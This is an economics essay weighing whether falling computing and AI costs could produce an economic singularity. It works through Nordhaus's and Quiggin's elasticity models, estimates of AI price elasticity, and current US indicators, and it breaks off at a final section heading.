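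Incomes in rich countries have risen about as much as Keynes expected, but a full-time job in most of them still takes 35 to 40 hours a week. One reason is that people now want things nobody could buy in 1930, such as jet travel and organ transplants. Another is that, as Keynes acknowledged, the desire to be better off than others may be insatiable. Even when everyone gets richer, for example, people still compete for the houses with the best views.

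Satiation with a single product is much more common. Households that have enough to eat don't buy twice as much food when their income doubles. If people had all the computation they wanted, they would spend any further savings on something else. Total output could keep growing, but computation would contribute less and less to that growth.

General satiation is unlikely to prevent an economic singularity from starting. At Nordhaus's threshold of 20% growth a year, incomes rise about 95-fold in 25 years, so someone on $50,000 would then earn nearly $5 million a year. Some people already earn that much and find plenty to buy, although they also save a large share. After another 25 years, the same person would earn around $450 million a year, and there is little evidence about whether most people would still want more. Much of what the rich buy today is the time of other people, such as cooks,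 drivers and private teachers, and not everyone can have a large staff unless machines do the work.

### Running out of customers

People may want more than they can pay for. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, argued in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) that automation could stop progress before the singularity by removing the customers on whom further investment depends. Machines that can do most routine jobs don't have to be as advanced as the machines that a singularity requires, so they should arrive first. If they put most workers out of a job, consumer spending would collapse, and companies would have no reason to pay for the next generation of machines.

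No company can prevent this on its own. A carmaker that replaces its workers saves all their wages but loses only the sales of the few cars they would have bought. So every company has a reason to automate, even if automation by all of them destroys their market.

Whether demand collapses depends on what happens to the money that workers no longer receive. For example, an economy might produce goods worth $100, pay $60 in wages and $40 in profits, and spend or invest all of that income. If machines halve the wage bill, workers receive $30, and owners receive $70 as long as companies still sell everything they make. If the owners spend or invest their additional $30, total demand stays at $100. If they spend only $15 of it and leave the rest idle, demand falls to $85, and companies have to cut production.

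Ford's conclusion therefore holds only if the income workers lose goes to people who neither spend nor invest it, and nobody intervenes. Competition might force companies to pass their savings on as lower prices, so that people who still have an income can buy more. Governments can also tax profits and give the money to people without work. In the example, a transfer of $30 restores the workers' original $60. Ford favours a guaranteed income for this reason, so he evidently doesn't regard the collapse as inevitable. Governments are also large customers. During the Second World War, the US government bought more than a third of the country's output, much of it weapons that households would not have bought.

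Investment creates demand. Companies that build data centres, power stations and robot factories buy steel, chips and electricity, whether or not laid-off workers are spending. The software company that He and colleagues studied is a small example, since a business, not a household, bought all the extra computation. Owners who expect high returns can keep investing their profits in more machines, so output can grow for years while the share that workers consume shrinks.

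Investors still have to believe that someone will eventually want what the machines produce. This could be a wealthy owner, a government or another company, but a sudden fall in consumer spending might still frighten investors and delay new machines by several years. Ford's argument is more convincing as a warning of a deep slump than as a reason growth could never take off.

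## What happens to the importance of an input when it becomes cheap

If investors keep buying more machines, the use of computation can grow for a long time. But its share of the economy may shrink, because each unit gets cheaper.

### Quiggin's two cases

In 2005, Quiggin accepted that chip speed and memory would keep doubling every two years, a thousandfold improvement over twenty years. He thought this could mean two very different things.

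Computers might keep doing mostly the same things, but very fast and at almost no cost. Once a word processor responds instantly, for example, a faster chip doesn't help anyone write more letters. Computers' contribution to growth would then fall towards zero. Productivity growth in the rest of the economy had been slowing for decades, so Quiggin expected the whole economy to end up close to stationary.

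Alternatively, digital technology might take over more and more activities, as it already had with photography and music, and each would then improve at the pace of computing. By Quiggin's estimate, productivity in communications grew by 4 or 5% a year for decades, but from around 1990 it grew by about 70% a year for the kinds that could go digital. He illustrated this with the move from 2,400-baud modems to megabit broadband in 15 years, which is about 50% a year if broadband means one megabit a second and 70% if it means seven. He didn't think this would necessarily produce Kurzweil's singularity, but a few years of such growth across the economy would make most economic forecasts worthless.

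### The share formula

Which of these happens depends, in Quiggin's account, on the price elasticity of demand for computation, written ε here. If the elasticity stays constant, the quantity Q that people buy at price p is

Q = k p^(−ε)

where k is a constant. Spending is price times quantity:

p × Q = k p^(1 − ε)

If total income in dollars stays the same, the value share of computing is therefore proportional to p^(1 − ε). As the price falls, the share falls if the elasticity is below 1, because the exponent is positive, and rises if the elasticity is above 1, because the exponent is negative. The table shows the effect of a thousandfold drop in the price of computing, starting from a share of 3%.

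| Elasticity | Use of computing | Spending on computing | New value share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times as much | 1/32 as much | 0.09% |
| 1 | 1,000 times as much | unchanged | 3% |
| 1.5 | 32,000 times as much | 32 times as much | 95% |

The growth in the last row can't continue unchanged. If the price halved once more, the formula would give a share of 134%, but spending on computing can't exceed total income. So the elasticity has to fall towards 1 as computing takes up more of the budget.

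A better formula uses the ratio of spending on computing to spending on everything else. This ratio is proportional to p^(1 − σ), where p is the price of computing and σ is the elasticity of substitution between computing and other goods. If σ is 1.5 and the ratio starts at 3 to 97, the thousandfold fall in price raises it to about 95 to 97, so computing's share of spending is 49%. Another thousandfold fall raises the share to about 97%, and it never reaches 100%.

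The share matters because a good's contribution to total growth is roughly its share times its rate of improvement. Computing that doubles every two years improves at about 35% a year, compounded continuously. At a 3% share it adds about one percentage point to growth, at 0.09% only 0.03 points, and at 49% about 17 points. In that last case, after two decades the economy would be growing at close to Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year.

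### The knife-edge

Economists call a result a knife-edge when only one value of a parameter allows steady growth. Quiggin used the term because growth of around 3% a year could continue only if the elasticity was very close to 1. Computing eventually becomes unimportant to the economy if the elasticity is lower, and eventually dominates the economy if it is higher.

Over a few decades, the difference between an elasticity of substitution just above 1 and one just below it matters less than this suggests. If computing's share starts at 3%, a thousandfold fall in price raises it only to 5.8% with an elasticity of 1.1, and lowers it to 1.5% with an elasticity of 0.9. Computing would then add about two percentage points to growth in the first case and about half a point in the second, instead of one. Either change would be noticeable, but neither would amount to a singularity or stagnation.

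The logarithmic returns described earlier could keep the elasticity close to 1, as Quiggin suspected. If every tenfold increase in computation is worth the same amount to a buyer, the value of one more unit is inversely proportional to the number already in use. A buyer who stops when the next unit is worth no more than its price will then use ten times as much computation when the price falls to a tenth. Total spending stays the same, so the elasticity is exactly 1. But this argument covers only existing uses, and new uses would push the elasticity higher.

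In 2005 he thought the evidence put the elasticity a little above 1. IT's share of total investment had risen significantly, but the part of the economy driven mainly by IT was still small. He thought the process could also slow down if inefficient software used up the gains from faster chips. In his draft review he was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but unlike most of Kurzweil's critics he wouldn't rule out much faster growth. Even a small probability of it would greatly change the expected returns on investment. For example, a 5% chance of 20% growth raises an average forecast of 3% to nearly 4%.

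### The Baumol effect and growth euphoria

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how sectors with slow productivity growth come to dominate spending, which is now called the Baumol effect. Quiggin noted in 2012 that a haircut takes as long as it did 100 years earlier. But as factories become more productive and wages rise, barbers' wages have to rise too, or barbers will find other jobs. Haircuts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep having their hair cut anyway, a growing part of their spending goes to a sector that hardly improves, and this holds back total growth.

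Nordhaus models it with two sectors, information and handicrafts, which use the same input. He shows that the ratio of their shares in spending changes at the rate

(σ − 1) × (h₁ − h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the rates at which productivity grows in information and in handicrafts. Suppose that productivity grows by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, and that people spend half their money on each. Total consumption then grows by 5% a year at first. The table shows what happens later.

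| Elasticity of substitution | Information share after 20 years | Growth after 20 years | Information share after 50 years | Growth after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 2.7% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 73% | 7.3% | 92% | 9.2% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, growth slows almost to a stop even though information technology improves as fast as ever. With an elasticity of 1.5, spending moves towards the fast-improving sector and total growth speeds up, which Nordhaus calls growth euphoria.

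Under growth euphoria, overall growth is an average of two growth rates, so it can't exceed the higher one. Nordhaus therefore argues that consumer demand alone can never produce unbounded growth, which would require elastic substitution in production. The limit can still be above his 20% threshold, since it is 10% in the example but would be about 35% for computing that doubles every two years.

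Euphoria can also take a long time to become noticeable. Nordhaus considers computers with a 2% share in 2000 and a relative price that falls by 10% a year. At an elasticity of 1.25, their share rises to 2.6% in a decade, which he says is almost exactly what happened. The extra 0.6 points of share, multiplied by 10%, add only 0.06 points to annual growth.

### Nordhaus's test on consumer spending

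Nordhaus used US data going back to 1929 on 89 categories of consumption, such as housing and food, to test whether categories gained or lost share of spending when their relative prices fell. Pooling all his subperiods, he found a coefficient of 0.19, so a category whose relative price fell by 10% lost about 2% of its share (not two percentage points). By the share formula, that corresponds to a price elasticity of about 0.8.

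Spending has therefore moved slightly towards categories with slow productivity growth, which Nordhaus estimates lowers overall growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. This is evidence for the Baumol effect, but the effect is tiny and unstable. From 1929 to 2012 the coefficient is 0.44, which implies an elasticity near 0.6. From 1990 to 2013 it is −0.17, which implies an elasticity of nearly 1.2, although this isn't statistically distinguishable from 1.

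Information technology is a partial exception to the general pattern. Nordhaus looked separately at six categories, such as internet services and telephones, which as a group gained share in every subperiod while their prices fell. Between 1990 and 2012, the relative price of information equipment fell by 21.1% a year and its share rose by 4.7% a year, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.2. But video equipment lost share although its price fell by 11.1% a year, and demand was not consistently elastic across the six categories.

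The test has gaps that matter for the singularity claim. The comparison between 1929 and 2012 covers only 48 categories, presumably because the others lack 1929 figures, so it probably leaves out many goods that grew from nothing. An average over many categories can also hide an important exception. Nordhaus acknowledges that a single sector with rapidly falling prices could come to account for all consumption, whatever happens in the other sectors.

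Most computing doesn't appear in household budgets. Businesses bought 77% of the IT goods and services sold in the United States in 2002. When an airline uses better computers, passengers pay for them through the ticket price, and the statistics count that money as spending on air travel.

Consumer IT might add more to productivity growth than official price data show. Nordhaus considers that statisticians might underestimate its productivity growth by 10% a year, which he regards as an upper limit. He calculates that this would add 0.025% a year to total productivity growth, and dismisses the effect as a result. But consumer IT makes up about 2.5% of GDP, and 10% of that is 0.25%, ten times his figure. That would be a sizeable correction when total factor productivity was growing by about 1% a year, though still far from a singularity.

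### Computing's share of the economy since 1985

IT's share of everything the economy produces is a more direct check. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides for a talk at Stanford, charts IT's share of US value added since 1985 on an axis that runs only from 3% to 4.5%. Jones notes that he carries about 100 million times as many transistors in his pocket as in the early 1970s. He concludes that computers are everywhere, but "rapid price declines dominate".

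The share formula implies that if a share stays between 3% and 4.5% while the price falls 10,000-fold, the elasticity is between about 0.96 and 1.04. At Nordhaus's long-run rate, the cost of computation falls that much in about 12 years. This calculation attributes every change in spending to price, and IT also includes work that hasn't become much cheaper, such as programming. Still, the US economy seems to have stayed close to Quiggin's knife-edge, an elasticity of 1, for four decades.

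Part of this result may come from the way statisticians measure computers. J. W. Mason, commenting under Quiggin's 2012 repost, gave the example of a million computers sold at $1,000 each one year and another million sold at the same price the next. If the statistical agency decides that one new computer equals 1.1 old ones, it records a 10% rise in quantity and a fall of about 9% in price. The measured elasticity is 1, although people bought the same number of machines at the same price.

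Mason found this pattern in official US data. Between 2001 and 2011 the dollar value of the country's computers rose by 3%, while the index of their quantity rose by 133%. These figures imply that the price fell by 56% and that the elasticity was about 1.04. Mason thought the true elasticity was lower and that computers were on their way to becoming free goods. He pointed out that the dollar value of all business equipment and software rose by 39% in the same decade, so computers' share of that total fell by about a quarter.

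That comparison needs no adjustment for quality, which makes it stronger evidence than the measured elasticity. But spending can move from computers to software and online services, so a smaller share for computers doesn't rule out a larger share for computing as a whole.

### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption instead of reducing it. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for this kind of rebound: improved efficiency and elastic demand for what the resource produces.

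Suppose a new engine does the same work with half the coal. If coal is the only cost, the price of steam power halves. With an elasticity of 0.5, people use 1.4 times as much steam power and burn 29% less coal. They would have burned 50% less if their use had not grown, so the extra use cancels about two fifths of the saving. With an elasticity of 1.5, they use 2.8 times as much steam power and burn 41% more coal. The Jevons paradox, like a rising value share, therefore requires an elasticity above 1.

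Writers on AI often apply the term "Jevons paradox" too loosely, to any large increase in use. A lower price increases use whenever the elasticity of demand is above zero. *State of AI* (2026) is a study of 100 trillion tokens processed by OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many language models. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and sellers charge for language models by the token. The study reports some evidence of the paradox in very cheap models, which people began to use for far more tasks. But more tokens don't establish the paradox unless spending or energy use rose too, and the study describes demand overall as inelastic.

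Electricity use is better evidence, but the cause of its growth is hard to identify. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on the environmental risks of AI, cites Meta's finding that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because these gains encouraged new uses. Meta might have wanted much more AI even without those gains, as its models improved and its competitors expanded. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* argues that reasoning AI removes the saturation points that used to limit demand for computation. If so, the elasticity could be higher for AI than for earlier software, but testing this requires data on prices and purchases.

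### AI prices and spending

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) collected prices from OpenRouter and found that a model of GPT-4's class became about 1,000 times cheaper within two years. Yet the average price customers paid stayed roughly level in 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Customers moved to better models instead of buying the old ones at much lower prices.

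In 2026 the average price fell too. In data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, the effective price US businesses paid per million tokens fell by 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68 by September (Fortune, 2026). Some sellers had cut their prices. In August, for example, OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Sol by 20% for input, to $4, and by a third for output, to $20, as a promotion lasting at least three months (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026).

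But businesses also chose cheaper models, and the most advanced models' share of their usage fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. Such a shift can lower the average price even if no seller changes a price.

A lower price per token also doesn't guarantee a lower price per task. If the price per token halves but a new model uses four times as many tokens on a task, the task costs twice as much. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) multiplies each model's price by the number of output tokens it needs for a fixed set of tests. The central estimate from April 2025 is a rise in the price per task, but the uncertainty ranges from a large fall to a rise more than four times as big. The data covered only 14 of the 87 models that offered the best value, so they don't show whether completing a task has become cheaper.

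Businesses' spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year, according to an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Demirer and colleagues cite. The evidence for 2026 is more mixed. The software company that He and colleagues studied increased its monthly spending on its main AI tool about 20-fold in nine months. But the top 1% of spenders in Ramp's data, who account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

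Despite rapid growth, the $8.4 billion spent is only about 0.03% of US output. If all of it went to services that became 1,000 times cheaper in two years, they would add only about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. Even a very large fall in price therefore adds little to measured growth while spending is low. AI's full contribution is larger, because this estimate excludes chat subscriptions and whatever the services are worth to customers beyond their price.

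### What rising revenue says about elasticity

AI revenue can rise while prices fall even if demand is inelastic, because customers may be spending more on new models that can do jobs the old ones couldn't. Suppose customers spend $2 million on a model one year. A year later, the same model costs a tenth as much, a better model is available at the old price, and customers spend $6 million in total. Attributing all the growth in spending to the fall in price gives an elasticity of about 1.5. But without the better model, customers might have bought the same number of tokens as before and spent $200,000, which would mean an elasticity of zero.

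Mason gave two further reasons why demand for computers looks more responsive to price than it is, and both apply to AI. Measured elasticity is always very high for a new product, because its use starts from nothing. Use also grows for reasons other than price, such as people learning what the product can do.

Demirer and colleagues hold quality nearly constant by comparing companies that sell access to the same open model, which anyone may run, at different prices. These comparisons within each model give an elasticity of 1.08 to 1.11. When they don't allow for differences between models, the estimate falls to 0.55, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular.

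These elasticities are for individual sellers, and much of the response comes from customers switching between sellers. If a seller cuts its price by 10% and gains 11% more business, mostly from its rivals, total use barely changes. OpenRouter also sends some requests automatically to cheaper sellers, which makes customers seem more sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues conclude that elasticity for the whole market is substantially below 1 in the short run, which is too low for the Jevons paradox.

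OpenAI cut the prices of two models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Most of the share they gained came from users switching from other companies' models, so these figures greatly overstate how much a general price cut would increase the use of AI.

In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis at New York University, Lisk (2026) also tried to estimate demand for closed models. Most of these models keep their launch price, and price changes within the same model account for only 0.02% of the variation in prices. Lisk therefore grouped each company's models into classes and found an elasticity of 0.78 for a class. This result depends on a guess about how much AI people use outside OpenRouter. The elasticity rose to 1.10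 when Lisk assumed that the market was 1.5 times the observed usage instead of twice.

The evidence from cloud computing, which has a longer history than language models, is inconclusive. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects three estimates for cloud computing, and the table compares them with those for language models.

| What the estimate covers | Price elasticity |
|---|---|
| Amazon's early cloud service, 2013 | 1.2 |
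| Groups of cloud machines, a more recent study | 0.63–0.94 |
| Cloud machines rented at variable or fixed prices, a more recent study | about 0.5 |
| One seller of one open language model | 1.08–1.11 |
| One company's language models in one class | 0.78, or 1.10 with a smaller assumed market |

All the language-model estimates include some switching, so the elasticity of the whole market is probably lower. At an elasticity of 0.8, for instance, a tenfold fall in price would cut spending by 37%. But spending more than doubled in the first half of 2025, which suggests that better models and new customers contributed more to the growth than lower prices did.

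The long-run elasticity could be considerably higher. Demirer and colleagues point out that firms need time to decide whether and how to use language models, so a price cut may have little effect within weeks but a large one over several years. A firm also won't redesign its work around AI for a discount that may end next month. Quiggin's fast case depends on activities that now use little computation coming to rely on it, a slow change that daily or weekly price data can't capture.

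## Whether computation can replace other inputs in production

Producers come to rely on computation when they find it can do work that used to require people, energy or materials. Nordhaus argues that the economic singularity depends mainly on how far this replacement can go. Consumer demand alone can't make growth unbounded, but when producers switch to computers, they can spend the extra output on more computers, and growth can keep rising.

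### Nordhaus's production model

In Nordhaus's model, an economy makes a single good from two inputs, labour (L) and information capital (K). Labour grows at a slow rate n or not at all, while the quality of information capital, A, improves at a fast, steady rate. People save a fixed fraction of output to buy more capital, and some of the old capital wears out.

Output grows at an average of the two inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of income:

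growth of output = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × n

Suppose that capital's share of income, α, is 30%, that the quality and quantity of capital together grow by 14% a year, and that labour doesn't grow. Output then grows by 4.2% a year.

The weights change as effective capital, AK, outgrows labour. If the elasticity of substitution σ is constant, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is proportional to

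(AK / L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

The exponent is negative when σ is below 1, zero when σ is 1, and positive when σ is above 1. The table shows what happens when the starting share is 30% and effective capital per worker rises a thousandfold.

| σ | Capital's share of income | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 1.4 times as high |
| 1 | 30% | 7.9 times as high |
| 1.25 | 63% | 24 times as high |
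| 2 | 93% | 104 times as high |

When σ is below 1, additional machines are of little use without more people to work with them. As machines become plentiful, the return on each one falls almost to zero, capital's share of income (α) falls towards zero, and output eventually grows only as fast as labour. At σ = 0.5, even an infinite amount of capital would raise output per worker by only 43%.

When σ is 1, α stays fixed. Capital and output eventually grow at the same rate, which is n plus α/(1 − α) times the growth rate of A. If α is 30% and A grows by 10% a year, output per worker grows by 4.3% a year indefinitely.

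With σ above 1, α rises towards 1, and output becomes proportional to effective capital. Twice as much computing then produces almost twice as much, even with the same number of workers. The growth rate becomes, if wear is ignored,

growth of output = h + s × Y/K

where h is the growth rate of A, s is the fraction of output saved and Y/K is output per unit of capital. Because Y/K itself grows at the rate h, each dollar of saving buys more growth than the last. If h is 10%, people save 20% of output and Y/K is 0.5, output grows by 20% a year. Seven years later Y/K has doubled and growth is 30%. After another seven years it is 50%, and it has no upper limit. Output therefore follows the double exponential pattern that Kurzweil claims for computing, not a finite-time singularity.

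Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation stays constant. Growth speeds up because capital earns a larger share of income and helps to produce more capital. The model does not include Good's loop, in which machines design better machines.

### Seventy years to the top of the chart

Nordhaus simulated the model with constant labour, a σ of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth exceeded 200% a year after about 70 years.

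The next table applies the same three assumptions to an economy in which capital earns 40% of income and is worth three years' output. People save 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. All growth rates are annual and continuously compounded.

| Year | Capital's share of income | Growth of output | Growth of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5% | 4% |
| 20 | 54% | 9% | 7% |
| 40 | 72% | 17% | 14% |
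| 60 | 91% | 44% | 36% |
| 70 | 97% | 86% | 69% |

Wages grow rapidly even as workers' share of income approaches zero. When only capital improves and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is constant, wages grow at 1/σ times the rate of output per worker. That is 80% of the rate here, where σ is 1.25. If σ were 5, wages would grow at 20% of the rate, and if machines were perfect substitutes for workers, wages wouldn't grow at all.

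Average wages can hide large differences between workers. Nordhaus considers a case in which computers replace unskilled workers perfectly but skilled workers only imperfectly. Unskilled wages then fall along with the price of computers, while skilled wages rise sharply. He compares the unskilled workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add long columns of figures at great speed but lost their work to calculating machines. If computers instead replaced doctors and teachers first, those professionals would take unskilled jobs, and wages would become more equal.

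### Energy and materials

Nordhaus's L includes every input other than information capital, not just labour, so a σ above 1 means that computation can also replace energy, land and minerals. He responds to the objection that physics forbids this by arguing that producers can in principle reduce their use of resources as fast as output grows. ENIAC, an early computer, needed about 55 watts for each operation per second. A desktop computer at the time of his paper needed 75 watts for ten trillion operations per second, so the energy per operation had fallen by a factor of roughly ten trillion.

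This example is about producing computation, which everyone agrees has become cheap. It doesn't show that a steelworks can replace ore and heat with software. Better control systems can reduce waste, but once the waste is gone, more computation can't reduce the amount of iron in a steel beam. Designers can sometimes use a lighter beam or another material, so σ isn't zero. The relevant value for the model is an average over many such cases, and nobody can infer it from the history of computers.

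### The tests and their later versions

Nordhaus looked for signs that the US economy was on the path with σ above 1. His 2015 working paper included two tests that he later dropped, and both were negative. On that path, the price of capital goods should fall at an increasing rate relative to wages, but he found that the annual fall had slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% between 2000 and 2012. Real wage growth had also slowed over the same periods, from 2.0% to 1.1% a year.

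In the January 2017 revision, Nordhaus replaced these with tests of σ and of mismeasurement, and he published the article with the revised set of six tests in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. The revision concludes plainly that the singularity is not near. In the published introduction, Nordhaus (2021) calls this conclusion "tentative" and adds that the tests can give early warning signs. The data are older than the publication date suggests. In the files deposited as *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the productivity file was last changed in September 2019 and the capital-stock file in June 2014. The detailed results below come from the 2017 revision.

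The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* includes current versions of three of the six tests. It is a set of 12 US indicators that the lab updates every month. For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019 and simulates how far the series could have drifted if the trend had gone flat in 2010. The lab counts a recent value above 80% of the simulations as mild evidence of a transformation, and one above 95% as strong evidence.

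| Test | Nordhaus (2017 revision) | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous | Left out |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
| Rising capital share of income | Positive, about 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Accelerating capital-output ratio | Negative | Left out |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive, over 100 years away | Mild to strong evidence |
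| Productivity gains hidden by mismeasurement | Negative | Left out |

### Substitution and productivity

Nordhaus estimated σ by comparing how income in US business was divided between capital and labour with the amount of capital per unit of labour. He found a σ of 1.08 for 1948–2014 as a whole, 0.93 up to 1965 and 1.19 afterwards. But when he allowed for technology that steadily favours one of the inputs, the estimate for the whole period fell to 0.66.

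Data on shares and quantities can't determine σ without a further assumption about technology. Suppose that capital per worker doubles and capital's share rises from 30% to 33%. If technological change favoured neither input, σ is 1.25. If σ is instead 0.8, the doubling alone would have cut capital's share to about 26%, and new technology that favoured capital must have raised it to 33%.

Other economists' estimates of σ between capital and labour fall on both sides of 1. Nordhaus cites two from 2014, one of 1.25 from worldwide data and one of 0.7 for US manufacturing. Albrecht writes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates are well below 1. Nordhaus concluded that "the data speak softly if at all". He also calculated elasticities for information capital alone, using changes in prices and shares of the capital stock. Information-processing equipment had an elasticity of 1.57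 over 1929–2015 but 0.71 after 2000, while software stayed above 1, at 1.25. The Stanford lab leaves this test out because such estimates are hard to keep current or to interpret.

Productivity growth is the most direct test, because a singularity would speed it up. US total factor productivity grew fastest in the 1950s and has grown slowly since 1970. Stanford's July 2026 edition finds no break from recent levels in total factor productivity or output per hour, and output growth is close to its historical average. Nordhaus's clearest negative result still holds after several years of rapid progress in AI.

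### Capital's share of income

In Nordhaus's data, capital's share of US income rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year after 1990 and by almost 0.5 points a year after 2000. The model predicts a rising share when σ is above 1. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when the share reaches about 80%. If the share kept rising by 0.47 points a year from roughly 40% in 2015, it would reach that level around 2100, and Nordhaus gives a margin of 20 years either way.

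His own model doesn't follow a straight line, however. In the second simulation above, capital's share takes about 48 years to rise from 40% to 80%, because capital accumulates faster as growth speeds up. That simulation isn't a better forecast, since it starts with output growth of about 5% a year, well above the recent US rate. But it shows that the date of 2100 depends heavily on an extrapolation that the theory doesn't support.

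It is also unclear why the capital share rose. Nordhaus notes that some analysts attribute much of the increase to housing or measurement errors. Higher profits from weaker competition would also raise it, since his measure counts all income that isn't pay for work. The Stanford lab classifies the capital share as strong evidence, but only because the old upward trend has continued. Its method compares current values with the 2010 level, so a trend that began long before modern AI can receive the highest rating without speeding up.

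### The amount and kind of capital

Nordhaus expected the ratio of quality-adjusted capital to output to rise at an increasing rate. Instead it fell by 0.5% a year in 1960–1990, 1.2% a year in the 1990s and 0.2% a year in 2000–2012. Computers grew relative to output, but the pace slowed from 21% a year in the 1990s to 6% after 2000.

This result is weaker evidence against a singularity than it seems, because the ratio can also rise when σ is below 1. If σ is 0.5 in Nordhaus's model, output per worker eventually stops growing while machines keep improving by 10% a year, so the ratio rises by 10% a year. If σ is above 1, the ratio eventually levels off, because output becomes proportional to effective capital. The Stanford lab dropped the test for a related reason. Once machines drive growth, each unit of capital should produce more and more output, so the capital-output ratio should fall.

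The makeup of the capital stock is more informative. If information capital takes over production, it should also take over the capital stock.

| Share of private fixed assets | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| of which computers | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Intellectual property | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| of which software | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

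Equipment and intellectual property together rose from 4.6% to 10.1% of the total in 52 years. If their combined share kept growing at that average rate, it would reach 80% in about another 137 years, in line with Nordhaus's estimate of more than a century. The estimate is rough because he took the 80% threshold from capital's share of income, which is a different quantity. His intellectual property category also includes films and pharmaceutical research, which aren't computation.

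These shares have since risen. According to the Stanford lab, information-processing equipment's share of business equipment has recovered to its level in the early 2000s, and software and research make up a growing part of all business capital. The recovery is consistent with the building of AI data centres in 2025 and 2026, although the indicator doesn't separate AI hardware from other equipment. A high share is weak evidence of a coming acceleration, since the earlier peak came at the end of the dot-com boom and no lasting acceleration followed.

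### Gains that the statistics might miss

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that Silicon Valley was raising productivity in ways that official statistics did not measure. For example, the camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 to make and was roughly as good as a separate camera priced at $100 to $200. Nordhaus estimated the gain from cheap photographs at about $25 billion in 2015, or around 0.14% of US output.

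To look for larger errors, he examined industries that use information technology. If statisticians underestimate how much an airline's computers have improved, the airline appears more productive because it seems to produce more from the same inputs. Unrecorded progress in computing should therefore show up as faster measured productivity growth in the industries that use it.

Nordhaus found no such pattern. From 1987–2000 to 2000–2014, productivity growth rose in 14 of the 34 industries and groups he lists and fell in the other 20. Computers and electronics had the fastest growth over the whole period, at 7.6% a year, but their rate fell from 11.0% in the first period to 4.5% in the second. The test works best where output is easy to measure, as with steel or corn, so it could miss large gains in health care or finance, where AI may matter a great deal. The Stanford lab has no regular data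 for an update but plans to add a measure of benefits that GDP leaves out.

### Interest rates and machines that make machines

Two of the indicators the Stanford lab added are closer to the mechanism of Nordhaus's model than some of his own tests. One is the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. More productive capital also raises the return on lending. Nordhaus's equations imply that interest rates rise as growth accelerates when σ is above 1, because output per unit of capital keeps rising, although he writes that rates would fall to zero.

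Interest rates respond to expectations, so they could rise before output does. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds as neutral in an earlier edition and as mild evidence by July 2026. Heavy government borrowing could also raise yields, so the change is hard to interpret.

The other indicator measures how much of the money spent on a product goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. A value of 100% would mean that machines could make more machines without paid labour. In electronics, the industry where one would expect this first, the share is flat or slightly falling. This is better evidence against an early singularity than the capital-output ratio, because unbounded growth in Nordhaus's model requires capital that reproduces itself with hardly any labour.

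Two of the 12 indicators show strong evidence, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. If nothing had changed since 2010, two or three would be expected to reach at least the mild level by chance. Six reached that level, but several of them overlap, such as the three measures of information capital. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

### How much warning the data could give

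Nordhaus's tests would give decades of warning if the economy followed his simulation, in which growth takes 20 years to rise from 9% to 17%. The warning could be much shorter if machines suddenly gained the ability to do most jobs.

Suppose such machines at first do 0.1% as much work as people, and their number doubles every year. If labour earns 60% of income and σ is 1, they add about 1% to output during the fifth year, 4% during the seventh and 19% during the tenth. An extra 1% is hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year. Growth would approach Nordhaus's threshold perhaps three or four years after the first clear sign, and statisticians would spend part of that time waiting for data and revising them.

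Productivity is a particularly late signal. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), when a technology affects the whole economy, its capabilities usually improve and its costs fall first, then firms adopt it and invest in it, and measurable productivity gains come last. By July 2026 the Stanford indicators for equipment, software and electricity had risen somewhat, while those for productivity had not. This pattern is consistent with both the early stage of a transformation and an investment boom that ends in disappointment.

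The tests are still useful against claims that the transformation is already under way. Even a sudden takeoff would need chips, power stations and factories, so investment should rise beforehand unless existing hardware is enough. But the lack of signs in current data supports a forecast for only the next few years, and Nordhaus's estimates of a century or more also assume that nothing will break the trend.

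### Machines that can do all human work

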